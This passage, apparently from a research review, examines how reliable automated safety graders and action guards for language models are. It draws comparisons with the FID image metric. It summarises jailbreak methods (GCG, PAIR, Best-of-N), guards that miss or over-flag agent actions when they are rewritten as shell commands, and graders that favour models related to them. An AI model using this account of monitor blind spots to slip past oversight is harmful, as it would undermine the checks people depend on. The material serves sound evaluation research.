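Bin Safi's data give this argument some support. All eight original graders rated Qwen's replies more compliant than Gemma's. A third model, Phi-4-mini, answered the same 900 prompts, and eight graders (six of the original ones and two added later) scored all three models. Seven of them ranked Qwen as the most compliant and Phi as the least. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which labeled none of Gemma's replies and two of Phi's as compliant.

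The order can change when the models have different graders. If one paper used Llama 3.3 70B to grade Qwen and another used Claude Opus 5 to grade Gemma, the rates would be 12.2% and 19.9%, and Qwen would look safer. Comparing those rates would be the same mistake as shrinking the real and generated images by different methods.

Using one grader throughout isn't always enough either. *Your Judge Is a Confound* (Tamsal and Rusert, 2026), which Bin Safi cites, compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the choice of evaluator could inflate the measured change in safety about threefold. This implies that the evaluator's bias differed before and after fine-tuning, since a constant bias would have canceled out.

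Other comparisons on fixed outputs show large differences between graders. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) ran two safety graders on the same 12 million replies from a small Qwen model. HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3% of them as unsafe and a Granite model flagged 4.4%, about 15 times as many, a difference that can't be due to chance. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examined Garak, a widely used program that scans models for vulnerabilities, and found that its scores could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator.

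### Changing the rubric

A score can also change while the grader stays the same. When Claude Opus 5 first graded Qwen's replies, its non-refusal rate, the share of replies that it didn't label as refusals, was 42.3%. Bin Safi then made three decisions about how to apply the rubric:

1. Some replies answered the opposite of the request, for example by explaining how to protect card data when the user had asked how to steal it. Counting these as evasions instead of refusals added 8.9 points.
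2. Counting an empty reply as a refusal if the model's hidden reasoning had refused took away 0.8 points.
3. Reconciling the labels from three separate grading sessions added 8.2 points.

Together these decisions raised the non-refusal rate by 16.3 points, to 58.7%, with the replies unchanged. The compliance rate rose only from 21.8% to 22.0%, because the decisions mostly concerned the boundary between refusal and evasion. The 8.2 points are the least reliable part of the result, because the instructions for the last step disclosed which way the earlier labels were biased.

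The limit on reply length might matter too. Bin Safi stopped each reply at 700 tokens (words or parts of words), and the rubric classed text that broke off mid-thought as gibberish. A model that spent its first 700 tokens on a story might have reached the harmful details later. The study didn't try other limits, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Rewording a rubric without changing its meaning has a smaller effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave graders a written safety policy and transcripts of AI agents at work. They reworded the policy, and three people checked that each new version meant the same as the original. Separately, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "must not" to "should avoid". The second column of the table shows how much more often rewording changed a verdict than repeating the original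 prompt did.

| Grader | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Restructuring the policy's sentences changed an extra 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, the largest effect of any single kind of rewording. DeepSeek-V3.2 was most sensitive to the position of exceptions. Listing them at the start of the policy, instead of beside the rules they applied to, changed an extra 9.1% of its verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model among the five, showed no extra changes, which contradicts the prediction for this kind of alteration.

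For every grader, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that graders respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. They also report that 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict changes were unreasonable, meaning that a harmless rewording changed the verdict on a clear-cut case. But rewording changed its verdicts no more often than repetition did, so many of these changes were probably random.

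The choice between strict and lenient policies matters more for safety scores than random changes, which partly cancel in a total. Switching to the lenient policy moved almost every changed verdict from unsafe to safe, so the unsafe rate fell by nearly the full 32 to 71 points. The graders were right to respond, since the policy had changed. The drop would be smaller on ordinary transcripts, because the researchers deliberately chose many borderline ones. Still, two developers could publish very different rates for the same behavior because one has a stricter policy, so readers need the rubric to interpret a published rate.

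### Similar totals

Some graders do give similar scores. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues had both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade about 3,150 replies from Llama 3 8B in ten languages. Overall, the share of replies graded unsafe was 1.93 percentage points higher with Haiku than with GPT-4o. The table shows four of the languages, with about 315 replies in each.

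| Language | Unsafe, GPT-4o | Unsafe, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Invalid, GPT-4o | Invalid, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Thai | 32 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Korean | 34 | 49 | 13 | 2 |
| Swahili | 129 | 133 | 94 | 71 |

The overall gap between the two graders is small compared with one of the study's main results, a 16.6-point rise in Gemma 2 2B's unsafe rate after fine-tuning. That rise would be visible with either grader. Llama 3 8B's unsafe rate rose by only 1.4 points, which is less than the gap between the graders and not statistically significant. So the prediction holds only for small differences between models.

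Two graders can flag the same number of replies and still disagree about which ones to flag. In Thai, GPT-4o and Haiku each flagged 32 replies. These could be the same 32, or two sets with no overlap, in which case the graders would disagree on 64 replies and agree on only about 80%. In general, if one grader flags *a* replies and another flags *b*, the number of disagreements can be as low as the difference between *a* and *b*, and as high as their sum if that sum is no more than the total number of replies.

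The study's check against people has the same limitation. People called 164 of 300 replies safe and GPT-4o called 150 safe, which the researchers describe as a 4.6% discrepancy. That is the lowest rate at which the two could have disagreed on individual replies, and the actual rate could be much higher.

Grading disagreements that cancel out in one test may not cancel out in another. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared grading procedures on 330 replies, 73 of which (22.1%) people had labeled as successful jailbreaks. The three procedures below all used the same Qwen model as the grader. JailbreakBench produces one overall verdict. StrongREJECT checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. The counts are calculated from Mu's published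 accuracy and error figures.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Misses | False alarms | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 6 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 8 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 18 | 30 | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench made three times as many mistakes as JADES but reported an ASR only 2.5 points higher, because its misses offset more than half of its false alarms. Suppose both procedures kept the same error rates when grading a safer model that complied in only 10 of 330 replies, or 3.0%. There would be few successful jailbreaks to miss, so misses would offset fewer of the false alarms. JADES would report an ASR of 6.6% and JailbreakBench 13.6%, widening the gap from 2.5 points to 7.

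The same procedure can also perform very differently across studies. Mu's figures imply that StrongREJECT caught 65 of the 73 successful jailbreaks, or 89%. *JailMeter* (2026) tested it on the same replies and found that it caught only about 26%. The two studies may have used different grader models or cutoffs, so a paper that names only "StrongREJECT" as its grader omits details that can greatly affect the score.

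## An object classifier used to score faces

Naming the exact grader makes scores easier to compare, but the grader may still be unsuited to the material. FID, for example, uses the same Inception network to score generated cats, churches and human faces, but the network's 1,000 ImageNet classes include several kinds of cat and no "face" or "person". Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues investigated which parts of a portrait affect FID when the network has no class for the person in it, in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022).

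### Heatmaps of a portrait

A single portrait doesn't have an FID, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured how one extra portrait affects the score of a set:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the Inception features for 50,000 real photographs and 49,999 generated portraits.
2. Add one more generated portrait and compute FID.
3. Go back to the point in the network just before it averages each feature over the whole picture. Here each of the 2,048 features is still an 8 × 8 grid, with one value for each region of the portrait.
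4. For every value in every grid, calculate how strongly a small change would affect FID.
5. Give each feature a weight based on those effects, add up the weighted grids and enlarge the result to the size of the portrait.

If Aᵏ is the grid for feature k, the calculation is

weight of feature k = average over the 64 regions of ( ∂FID / ∂Aᵏ )²

heatmap = sum over all features of weight × Aᵏ

In portraits from StyleGAN2, the regions that mattered most to FID were usually outside the face. They coincided with whatever object the Inception network gave the highest probability, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduate's mortarboard. The average heatmap for 50,000 portraits had the same pattern. To check the method, the researchers added noise to half of each picture. FID rose more when the noise was in the half the heatmap marked as important.

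The pattern follows from the network's training. The network calculates scores for the 1,000 classes from the 2,048 features in one simple step, so the features mostly record evidence for and against those classes. There is no class for faces, so a portrait's features depend heavily on clothing and background. By contrast, heatmaps for generated cats mostly covered the cat, although a washbasin behind it could still affect the score.

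### Choosing portraits by class

If FID depends on these objects, choosing portraits with the right mix of them should improve the score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this without changing the generator or any of its images. Suppose the network's top class is "seat belt" for 1,500 of the 50,000 real photographs. They would keep 1,500 generated portraits with that top class, discard any extras, and do the same for every other class.

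In a stronger version, they generated 250,000 portraits and searched for the selection with the lowest FID, which roughly matched all the features at once. They then scored both selections with other networks.

| Network used for scoring | Random portraits | Top class matched | All features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
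| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

The distance computed with features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, fell almost as much as FID when only the top class was matched. The distance computed with features from CLIP, which was trained on images and captions instead, barely changed. CLIP's distance can still respond to better images, since it fell by about 40% in a different comparison where the images visibly improved.

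The portraits that the search favored and those it avoided contained similar shares of realistic faces and obvious flaws, even though the search lowered FID by 66.4%, which would normally count as a major breakthrough. Most of the drop came from a few classes per picture. Matching only the most likely classes lowered FID steeply, while matching the same number from the middle of the network's ranking lowered it much less.

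The missing face class can't explain the whole effect. The same search cut FID for generated cats by 63.0%, almost as much as for faces, even though ImageNet has cat classes. The CLIP-based distance for the cats fell by 10.7%, so somewhat more of the improvement may have been real than for faces. The lack of a suitable class explains why FID responds to the wrong parts of a portrait, but selecting images can exploit the classifier's features even when a suitable class exists.

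### Faces and churches

Nobody would select portraits this way in an ordinary comparison, but one generator may happen to reproduce the seat belts and bow ties better than another. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues, 2023) reports a possible case in a comparison of DDPM, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise, with StyleSwin, a GAN. The paper scores them with FID, with a distance based on DINOv2 features, and with its own wavelet distance, which needs no trained network. The wavelet distance splits images into bands of coarse and fine detail, calculates a Fréchet distance for each band and averages the results.

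| Images | Generator | FID | DINOv2 distance | Wavelet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | DDPM | 19.1 | 341.8 | 4.70 |
| Celebrity portraits | StyleSwin | 23.3 | 255.4 | 1.53 |
| Churches | DDPM | 9.5 | 454.4 | 3.55 |
| Churches | StyleSwin | 3.2 | 436.0 | 2.84 |

All three distances favor StyleSwin on churches, but on portraits FID alone favors DDPM. A generator can be good at churches and bad at faces, so FID's reversal isn't necessarily a mistake. But the Inception network's top classes for DDPM's portraits were closer to those for the real photographs than StyleSwin's were, which would lower DDPM's FID whether or not its faces looked better. On churches, the two generators had similar mixes of classes. Veeramacheneni and colleagues consider StyleSwin's portraits better, but their user studies didn't include this pair, so the evidence that FID is wrong comes mainly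 from the other two distances.

They also repeated the search for a favorable selection of portraits. FID fell by 52.5% and the DINOv2 distance by 1.5%, while the wavelet distance got 17.8% worse. Retraining the Inception network on celebrity faces reversed FID's ranking of another pair of generators, one of which had shared training with the metric. Retraining it on photographs of crops didn't help, possibly because there were only 3,600 photographs.

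### Cues that accompany harm

A grader's equivalent of the seat belt is a feature that correlates with harm or harmlessness in the data used to build it. Harmful replies often contain alarming words, for example, and replies that contain a refusal are usually harmless. A grader that relies on such cues can do well until it grades replies where those cues no longer predict harm.

Suppose a grader labels a reply harmless if it contains a refusal and harmful otherwise. Its builders test it on 100 harmful replies, 5 of which contain a refusal, and 100 harmless replies, 95 of which do. It labels 190 of the 200 correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. Someone then uses it on replies to garbled prompts. Half of these replies are harmful, half are rambling but harmless, and none contains a refusal. The grader labels them all harmful, so its accuracy is 50%.

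The prediction is that a grader's sensitivity or specificity will drop on a new kind of output, and that its new errors will follow cues of this sort. The prediction is wrong if both measures stay the same, and only its first half is right if one drops but the new errors are unrelated to such cues. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) already provides direct evidence for one cue, having found that safety graders can learn to treat refusal phrases as a sign that a reply is harmless.

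### Graders on the output of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on replies to jailbreak attacks, which can look very different from the replies their developers used for validation. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five types of attack:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, several times.
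- GCG adds a string of characters, found by a search, that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing.
- GCG-REINFORCE runs a similar search but also uses a grader's scores to guide it.
- PAIR has another language model keep rewriting the request.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters in the request and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

A version of the StrongREJECT grader scored all the replies, and people then labeled a sample of 6,642 that it had flagged. The researchers labeled 2,370 of these, and hired labelers, who had to pass a short quiz, labeled the rest. The scale ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a reply rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of the hired labelers' verdicts.

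People rated 1,437 of the replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless.) StrongREJECT's precision in this sample was therefore about 22%. Mu's figures for StrongREJECT imply a precision of 81%, though with a different model and different replies.

The researchers then gave four other graders 2,746 of the replies, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the graders' accuracy scores were close to that. For example, HarmBench's own classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct prompting and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

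A badly chosen cutoff can make a good grader look bad, so the researchers also calculated the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect grader gets 1. For JailJudge, a grader built to detect jailbreaks, the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's replies ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, too low for any cutoff to have made it reliable on these replies.

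### Correcting the attack success rate

False alarms on this scale can change which attack looks most effective. The researchers corrected for them with

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR but the lowest corrected one. Its thousands of tries per request let false alarms accumulate.

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures the grader missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the reported ASR was 12.5% and the precision 64%, so the corrected ASR would be 8%, while the true rate was 10%. The correction can also lower the ASR too much when a request has several flagged replies, because the attack worked if even one of them is truly harmful. For this reason, the researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

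### Wrong together

Combining several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. The researchers took the replies that all but one of the graders had misjudged and checked how often the remaining grader was right. If the graders' mistakes were unrelated, it should have done about as well as usual. Instead, graders that were right on 51% to 59% of all replies were right on only 17% to 30% of these.

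The graders' average scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings either. For some requests the graders were almost unanimous and still mostly wrong. They may share a tendency to flag too much, or the same kinds of content may confuse them all. The published accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Easy cases and older graders

The main result, that graders do little better than chance, depends heavily on which replies people labeled. StrongREJECT had filtered out most plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to grade. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies, and 9,000 are refusals that a grader always gets right. If the grader is right on 55% of the other 1,000, its accuracy is 95.5% on all the replies and 55% on the difficult ones. The lower figure is more relevant to attack success rate, because every reply that this grader flags comes from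 the difficult group.

StrongREJECT's low precision is more solid evidence, since measuring precision requires only flagged replies. But the filter makes it impossible to measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

The filter also makes the prediction harder to test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares its accuracies with the high agreement that other studies reported on ordinary replies, so part of the drop could come from removing the easy cases. Comparisons within the study avoid this problem because all its replies went through the same filter. The balanced set averages about 137 replies for each combination of model and attack, so the 13-point gap between HarmBench's accuracy on the Llama and Gemma replies has a standard error of about 6 points. This is fairly good evidence that accuracy depends on the tested model, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

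*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition team's account of the safety classifiers it tried, gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison. One classifier, based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on test data of a different kind, which the team called a "validation illusion".

The coin-flip study has two other limits as evidence about current safety evaluations. All four graders were open models from 2024, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that developers now use. The labels also measured compliance rather than correctness, so malicious code that wouldn't run still counted as harmful if the model had tried to comply. A grader that looked for usable information would therefore sometimes disagree with the labels for a good reason. But this broad definition of harm can't explain StrongREJECT's false alarms, because a stricter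 one would have made even more of its flags false.

### Violence and financial advice

Graders may also do worse on some kinds of harm than others, as FID does on faces. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) compared six graders on two groups of replies by GPT-4o mini. The first group had 56 replies to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, and the second had 300 replies to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating someone's credit score.

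They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The graders' alpha on whether the English replies were safe was 0.60 for the violence group and −0.04 for the advice group. The researchers conclude that language models are poor at judging the safety of advice. But without human labels, the study can't show which graders were wrong, only that they disagreed.

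Much of the disagreement about financial advice may come from one grader, Claude Haiku 4.5. It called most replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the others called most of them safe. Six graders form 15 pairs, and Haiku belongs to five of them. If the other five graders called every reply safe and Haiku called 79% unsafe, pairs would agree about 74% of the time on average, as the study found. The low alpha may therefore reflect the graders' different policies on financial advice more than an inability to read it.

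The agreement about violence also has a simple explanation. GPT-4o mini refused many of those requests, and the graders agreed very closely on which replies were refusals (alpha of 0.90). Replies in the advice group almost never contained a refusal. As the prediction implies, the graders agreed when there was an obvious cue and disagreed when there wasn't, although refusing to help with violence really is safe.

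In the examples that Vishnubhotla and colleagues read, Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at recognizing suitable content than at detecting a missing warning. It labeled one English reply safe but labeled the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning.

The type of task can also mislead a grader. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety graders, describes a reply that translated harmful text. One grader, YuFeng-XGuard, seems to have treated the reply as a harmless translation, while another, MD-Judge, correctly classified it as harmful. A grader's reliability depended on both the category of harm and how the request disguised it.

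### Transcripts of agents

The record of an AI agent at work differs greatly from a chat reply because it contains tool calls, file contents and error messages as well as ordinary text. The largest comparison of model grades with human labels on such records comes from government AI safety institutes and their partners in nine jurisdictions. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Two language models graded the transcripts, and people labeled them separately.

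The larger grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. People passed about 35% of the runs overall, so a program that failed every run would have disagreed with them on roughly 35%. The graders did no better than such a program in their worst languages.

The disagreement was greater than in the institutes' earlier tests of chat replies, which fits the prediction, but the models, tasks and languages also differed. The graders were usually more lenient than people. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the graders wrongly classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as partial compliance, while some graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

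People don't always agree about such cases either. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people labeled each of 160 agent transcripts and agreed on 128, or 80.0%. A GPT-5.4 grader matched the individual human labels 78.1% of the time, almost as often as the two people agreed with each other. On the 32 transcripts where the two people disagreed, the grader was bound to match exactly one of them, so the other 128 are more informative. On those, it matched the shared human label 109 times, or 85.2%.

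An even newer grader, Claude Opus 5.5, matched people's safety verdicts on 269 of 300 everyday conversations involving images (89.7%) in *DailySafe* (2026). These were not agent tasks, and the reviewers rechecked their disagreements with the grader, which may have raised the figure.

Without special training, smaller graders do much worse at judging agents. In *BraveGuard* (2026), existing safety classifiers averaged 38.79% accuracy on transcripts of agents operating a computer. Three such classifiers averaged 82.38% after training on similar transcripts. One of the three also reached 86.4% on a separate benchmark with a different transcript format, so what it learned wasn't limited to one format.

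A stronger underlying model doesn't guarantee that a result will carry over to unfamiliar material. *OSGuard* (2026) tested DeAction, a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check an agent's actions. DeAction's previously reported accuracy was 84% on another set of computer-use actions, but it scored 58% on OSGuard's set. The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty and in how they define an unsafe action, so the 26-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar material.

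### The same action as a shell command

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) removed this uncertainty by changing only how an action was written. It studied guards, graders that approve or block an agent's action before it runs. Developers usually test guards on JSON tool calls, which name the tool and list its inputs in a structured format, but many coding agents write shell commands, the text instructions a programmer types into a terminal.

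The researchers used a program to rewrite JSON calls as shell commands, and converted each command back to check that nothing had been lost. The user's request, the earlier conversation and the correct label stayed the same. The table shows the results for harmless actions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The first five guards are small models built for grading agents, and the other four are general-purpose models.

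| Guard | False positive rate, JSON | Change with shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.8 points |

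The prediction holds for four of the five specialized guards and largely fails for the general-purpose models. TS-Guard is the clearest case, because it was accurate before the change. The other three, Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, were already inaccurate on the JSON calls, and were designed to read whole transcripts or plans instead of single actions. StepGuard was barely affected, even though it also learned from JSON calls. Its training included pairs of different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to attend to the action itself, but five guards are too few to establish the reason.

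An error like TS-Guard's could badly distort a comparison between agents. Suppose two agents have the same rate of unsafe actions, 5%, but one uses JSON and the other writes shell commands. TS-Guard had a sensitivity of 88% and a false positive rate of 7.8% with JSON, compared with about 95% and 29% with shell commands. By the formula for reported ASR, it would flag about 12% of the first agent's actions and 32% of the second's.

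Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested the effect of the agent's explanation of what it is about to do. When they deleted the explanation and left the action unchanged, AgentDoG's false positive rate on AgentDojo rose by 11.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 3.2 points. Claude Sonnet 5 caught as many unsafe actions as before. In AgentDojo, the explanation often repeats the malicious instruction that the agent has just read, so a guard that relies on it may block an agent for mentioning an attack, even when the next action is harmless.

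## Generators that share training with the metric

A generator can accidentally gain the same kind of advantage that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues created deliberately by selecting portraits with the right seat belts and bow ties. This seems to have happened to FastGAN, a small GAN, when researchers added an ImageNet classifier to its training.

### FastGAN and the ImageNet discriminator

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator is trained with the discriminator's gradients to make its pictures harder to distinguish from real ones. Most discriminators are trained from scratch on pixels. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) instead passed every picture through a fixed network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and trained the discriminator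 on that network's features. They mixed the features with fixed random weights so that the discriminator couldn't rely on only a few of them.

FastGAN's FID improved. On churches, the model needed 1.1 million training images to beat the FID that StyleGAN2 had reached after 88 million. On faces, its FID fell from 12.69 to 3.39.

Sauer and colleagues also ran a human study with 28 participants and ten sets of images. For each set, participants saw real photographs and then three pairs of sheets, each with nine random images. They compared the two sheets in each pair on realism (how closely the images resembled the real ones) and variety. The table gives the results for faces. Lower is better for both distances, and the last two columns show each source's share of all wins.

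| Source of the faces | FID | CLIP distance | Wins for realism | Wins for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastGAN | 12.69 | 19.23 | 2% | 4% |
| FastGAN with ImageNet features | 3.39 | 7.55 | 5% | 12% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 7.32 | 10.3 | 32% | 24% |
| Real photographs | | | 61% | 60% |

StyleGAN2-ADA had more than twice the FID of the modified FastGAN but won far more often. If every participant judged three pairs of face sheets, there were 84 comparisons, of which StyleGAN2-ADA won about 27 and the modified FastGAN about four. The sample is small, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

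Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then compared the modified FastGAN with a StyleGAN2 that had roughly the same FID and similar variety. FastGAN's faces had visibly more distortions, and its CLIP distance was much worse. The researchers judged the images by eye and did not collect ratings, so the only human ratings come from the earlier study, where the FIDs were far apart.

### How the features leak

Sauer and colleagues prove that, under ideal training, the generator's pictures match the feature distribution of the real photographs, as measured by the network that feeds the discriminator. That network is an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet classification, as the Inception network was. If too few generated portraits contain something like a seat belt, the discriminator can use the shortage to spot them, and its gradients push the generator to correct it, which improves FID.

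Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call this an accidental leak of information from the pretrained network. Sauer and colleagues had avoided the Inception network because FID uses it, but two ImageNet classifiers can respond to much the same features. For example, class matching lowered the ResNet-50 distance almost as much as it lowered FID.

The leak of ImageNet features probably isn't the whole explanation. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet classes, yet in Sauer and colleagues' tests the CLIP distance also rated the modified FastGAN above StyleGAN2-ADA on faces, so it mispredicted people's preferences just as FID did. In another test, on churches, they fed the discriminator features from two versions of the same network design. FID was 4.40 with the version trained on ImageNet and 3.80 with the version trained by CLIP's method, although a leak should have favored the ImageNet version.

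ImageNet features also made many pictures better. Across all ten image sets, the modified FastGAN won 25% of the realism comparisons and StyleGAN2-ADA won 15%. A good score can still be correct when the generator shares training with the metric, but it is harder to interpret.

### Deserved and undeserved grades

A language model and its grader can share training because the same developer built both from similar data, one learned from the other's answers, or both learned the same safety policy. If the FastGAN result carries over to safety grading, such a model will look safer than it is, even if nobody optimizes for the grade. This prediction is wrong if related graders are no more lenient than unrelated ones toward equally safe models.

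A low failure rate from a related grader may reflect the grader's bias or a safe model. To tell which, a tester can have two graders score the same replies from two models, with each grader related to one of the models. Suppose model A truly fails 4% of the time and model B 8%. Grader A's false alarms add 2 points to every model's rate, and each grader's bias lowers the rate of the model related to it by 1.5 points.

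| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| Grader B | 4.0% | 6.5% |

Grader A reports a higher failure rate for its own relative than grader B does, so a quick look would suggest no favoritism. But the gap between the models is 5.5 points with grader A and only 2.5 with grader B. The average discount for relatives is half the difference:

discount = ½ × [ (10.0 − 4.5) − (6.5 − 4.0) ] = 1.5 points

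The models' true failure rates and each grader's general strictness cancel out. With 1,000 replies from each model, the standard error of the discount would be at most about 0.8 points, so a discount of this size would be barely detectable.

The calculation gives an average, so one grader may account for the entire discount. It also can't rule out that grader A grades model A's replies more accurately. Ruling that out requires human labels, which show whether a grader's mistakes favor the related model.

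### Preference leakage

Researchers first studied the simplest case, a model grading its own answers. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could recognize their own answers and preferred them. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve.

FastGAN is closer to a student that learned from its grader. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this relationship directly in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, so the three students differed only in their teacher. The copies started without chat training, since that training might have included other models' answers. The three teachers then acted as graders and compared the students' answers to questions from two general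 benchmarks.

The leakage score for a pair of students measures how much better each one does with its own teacher as the grader:

leakage = average over both students of (win rate with own teacher − mean win rate) / mean win rate

If a student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher grades and 38% when the other teacher does, the mean over the two teachers is 50%, and the student's share of the score is 12/50, or 24%.

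| Teachers compared | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Because both teachers graded the same answers, a difference in the students' quality can't explain the high scores. But all the high scores involve Gemini. Either Gemini favored its students more than the other teachers did, or GPT-4o and Llama have such similar preferences that neither could favor its own student over the other's.

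The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. The Mistral students' score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the graders were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the two teachers. For evenly matched students, a score of 8.9% is equivalent to win rates of about 54% and 46%. With graders from older series by the same developers, the score was 2.8%. But it was still about 20% when a student taught a second student and the original teachers graded the second one.

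The type of training also mattered. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers, instead of writing answers for the students to imitate, the leakage score was 5.2%. It was −2.7% when the students only saw a few of the teachers' answers as examples in the prompt, without training on them. The score rose as Li and colleagues mixed more of a teacher's answers into the training data, and they found no safe threshold.

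The teachers seemed unable to identify their own student's answers, doing about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. Style seems to be one of those traces. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as a grader, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

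Li and colleagues also checked GPT-4's verdicts against human labels, on pairs of answers in which one came from a model trained on GPT outputs. They measured

error bias = share of the student's losses that GPT-4 called wins − share of its wins that GPT-4 called losses

A grader that makes mistakes equally in both directions scores zero. GPT-4 scored 17.8 points, so its mistakes favored the student. Paraphrasing the answers first didn't lower the score (18.7), which suggests that style matters less here than the rewriting experiment implies. The test also didn't include a grader unrelated to GPT-4, and such a grader might favor the same answers, for example because they are longer.

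### Shared mistakes

Models with no known connection can still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a statistic called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If both models put an average of 80% probability on the right answer and each question has four options, both should pick the right answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28, where zero would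 mean that they agree no more than their accuracy explains.

The experiment used 8,707 difficult exam questions that also make sense without answer options. Nine graders marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions gave each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each grader.

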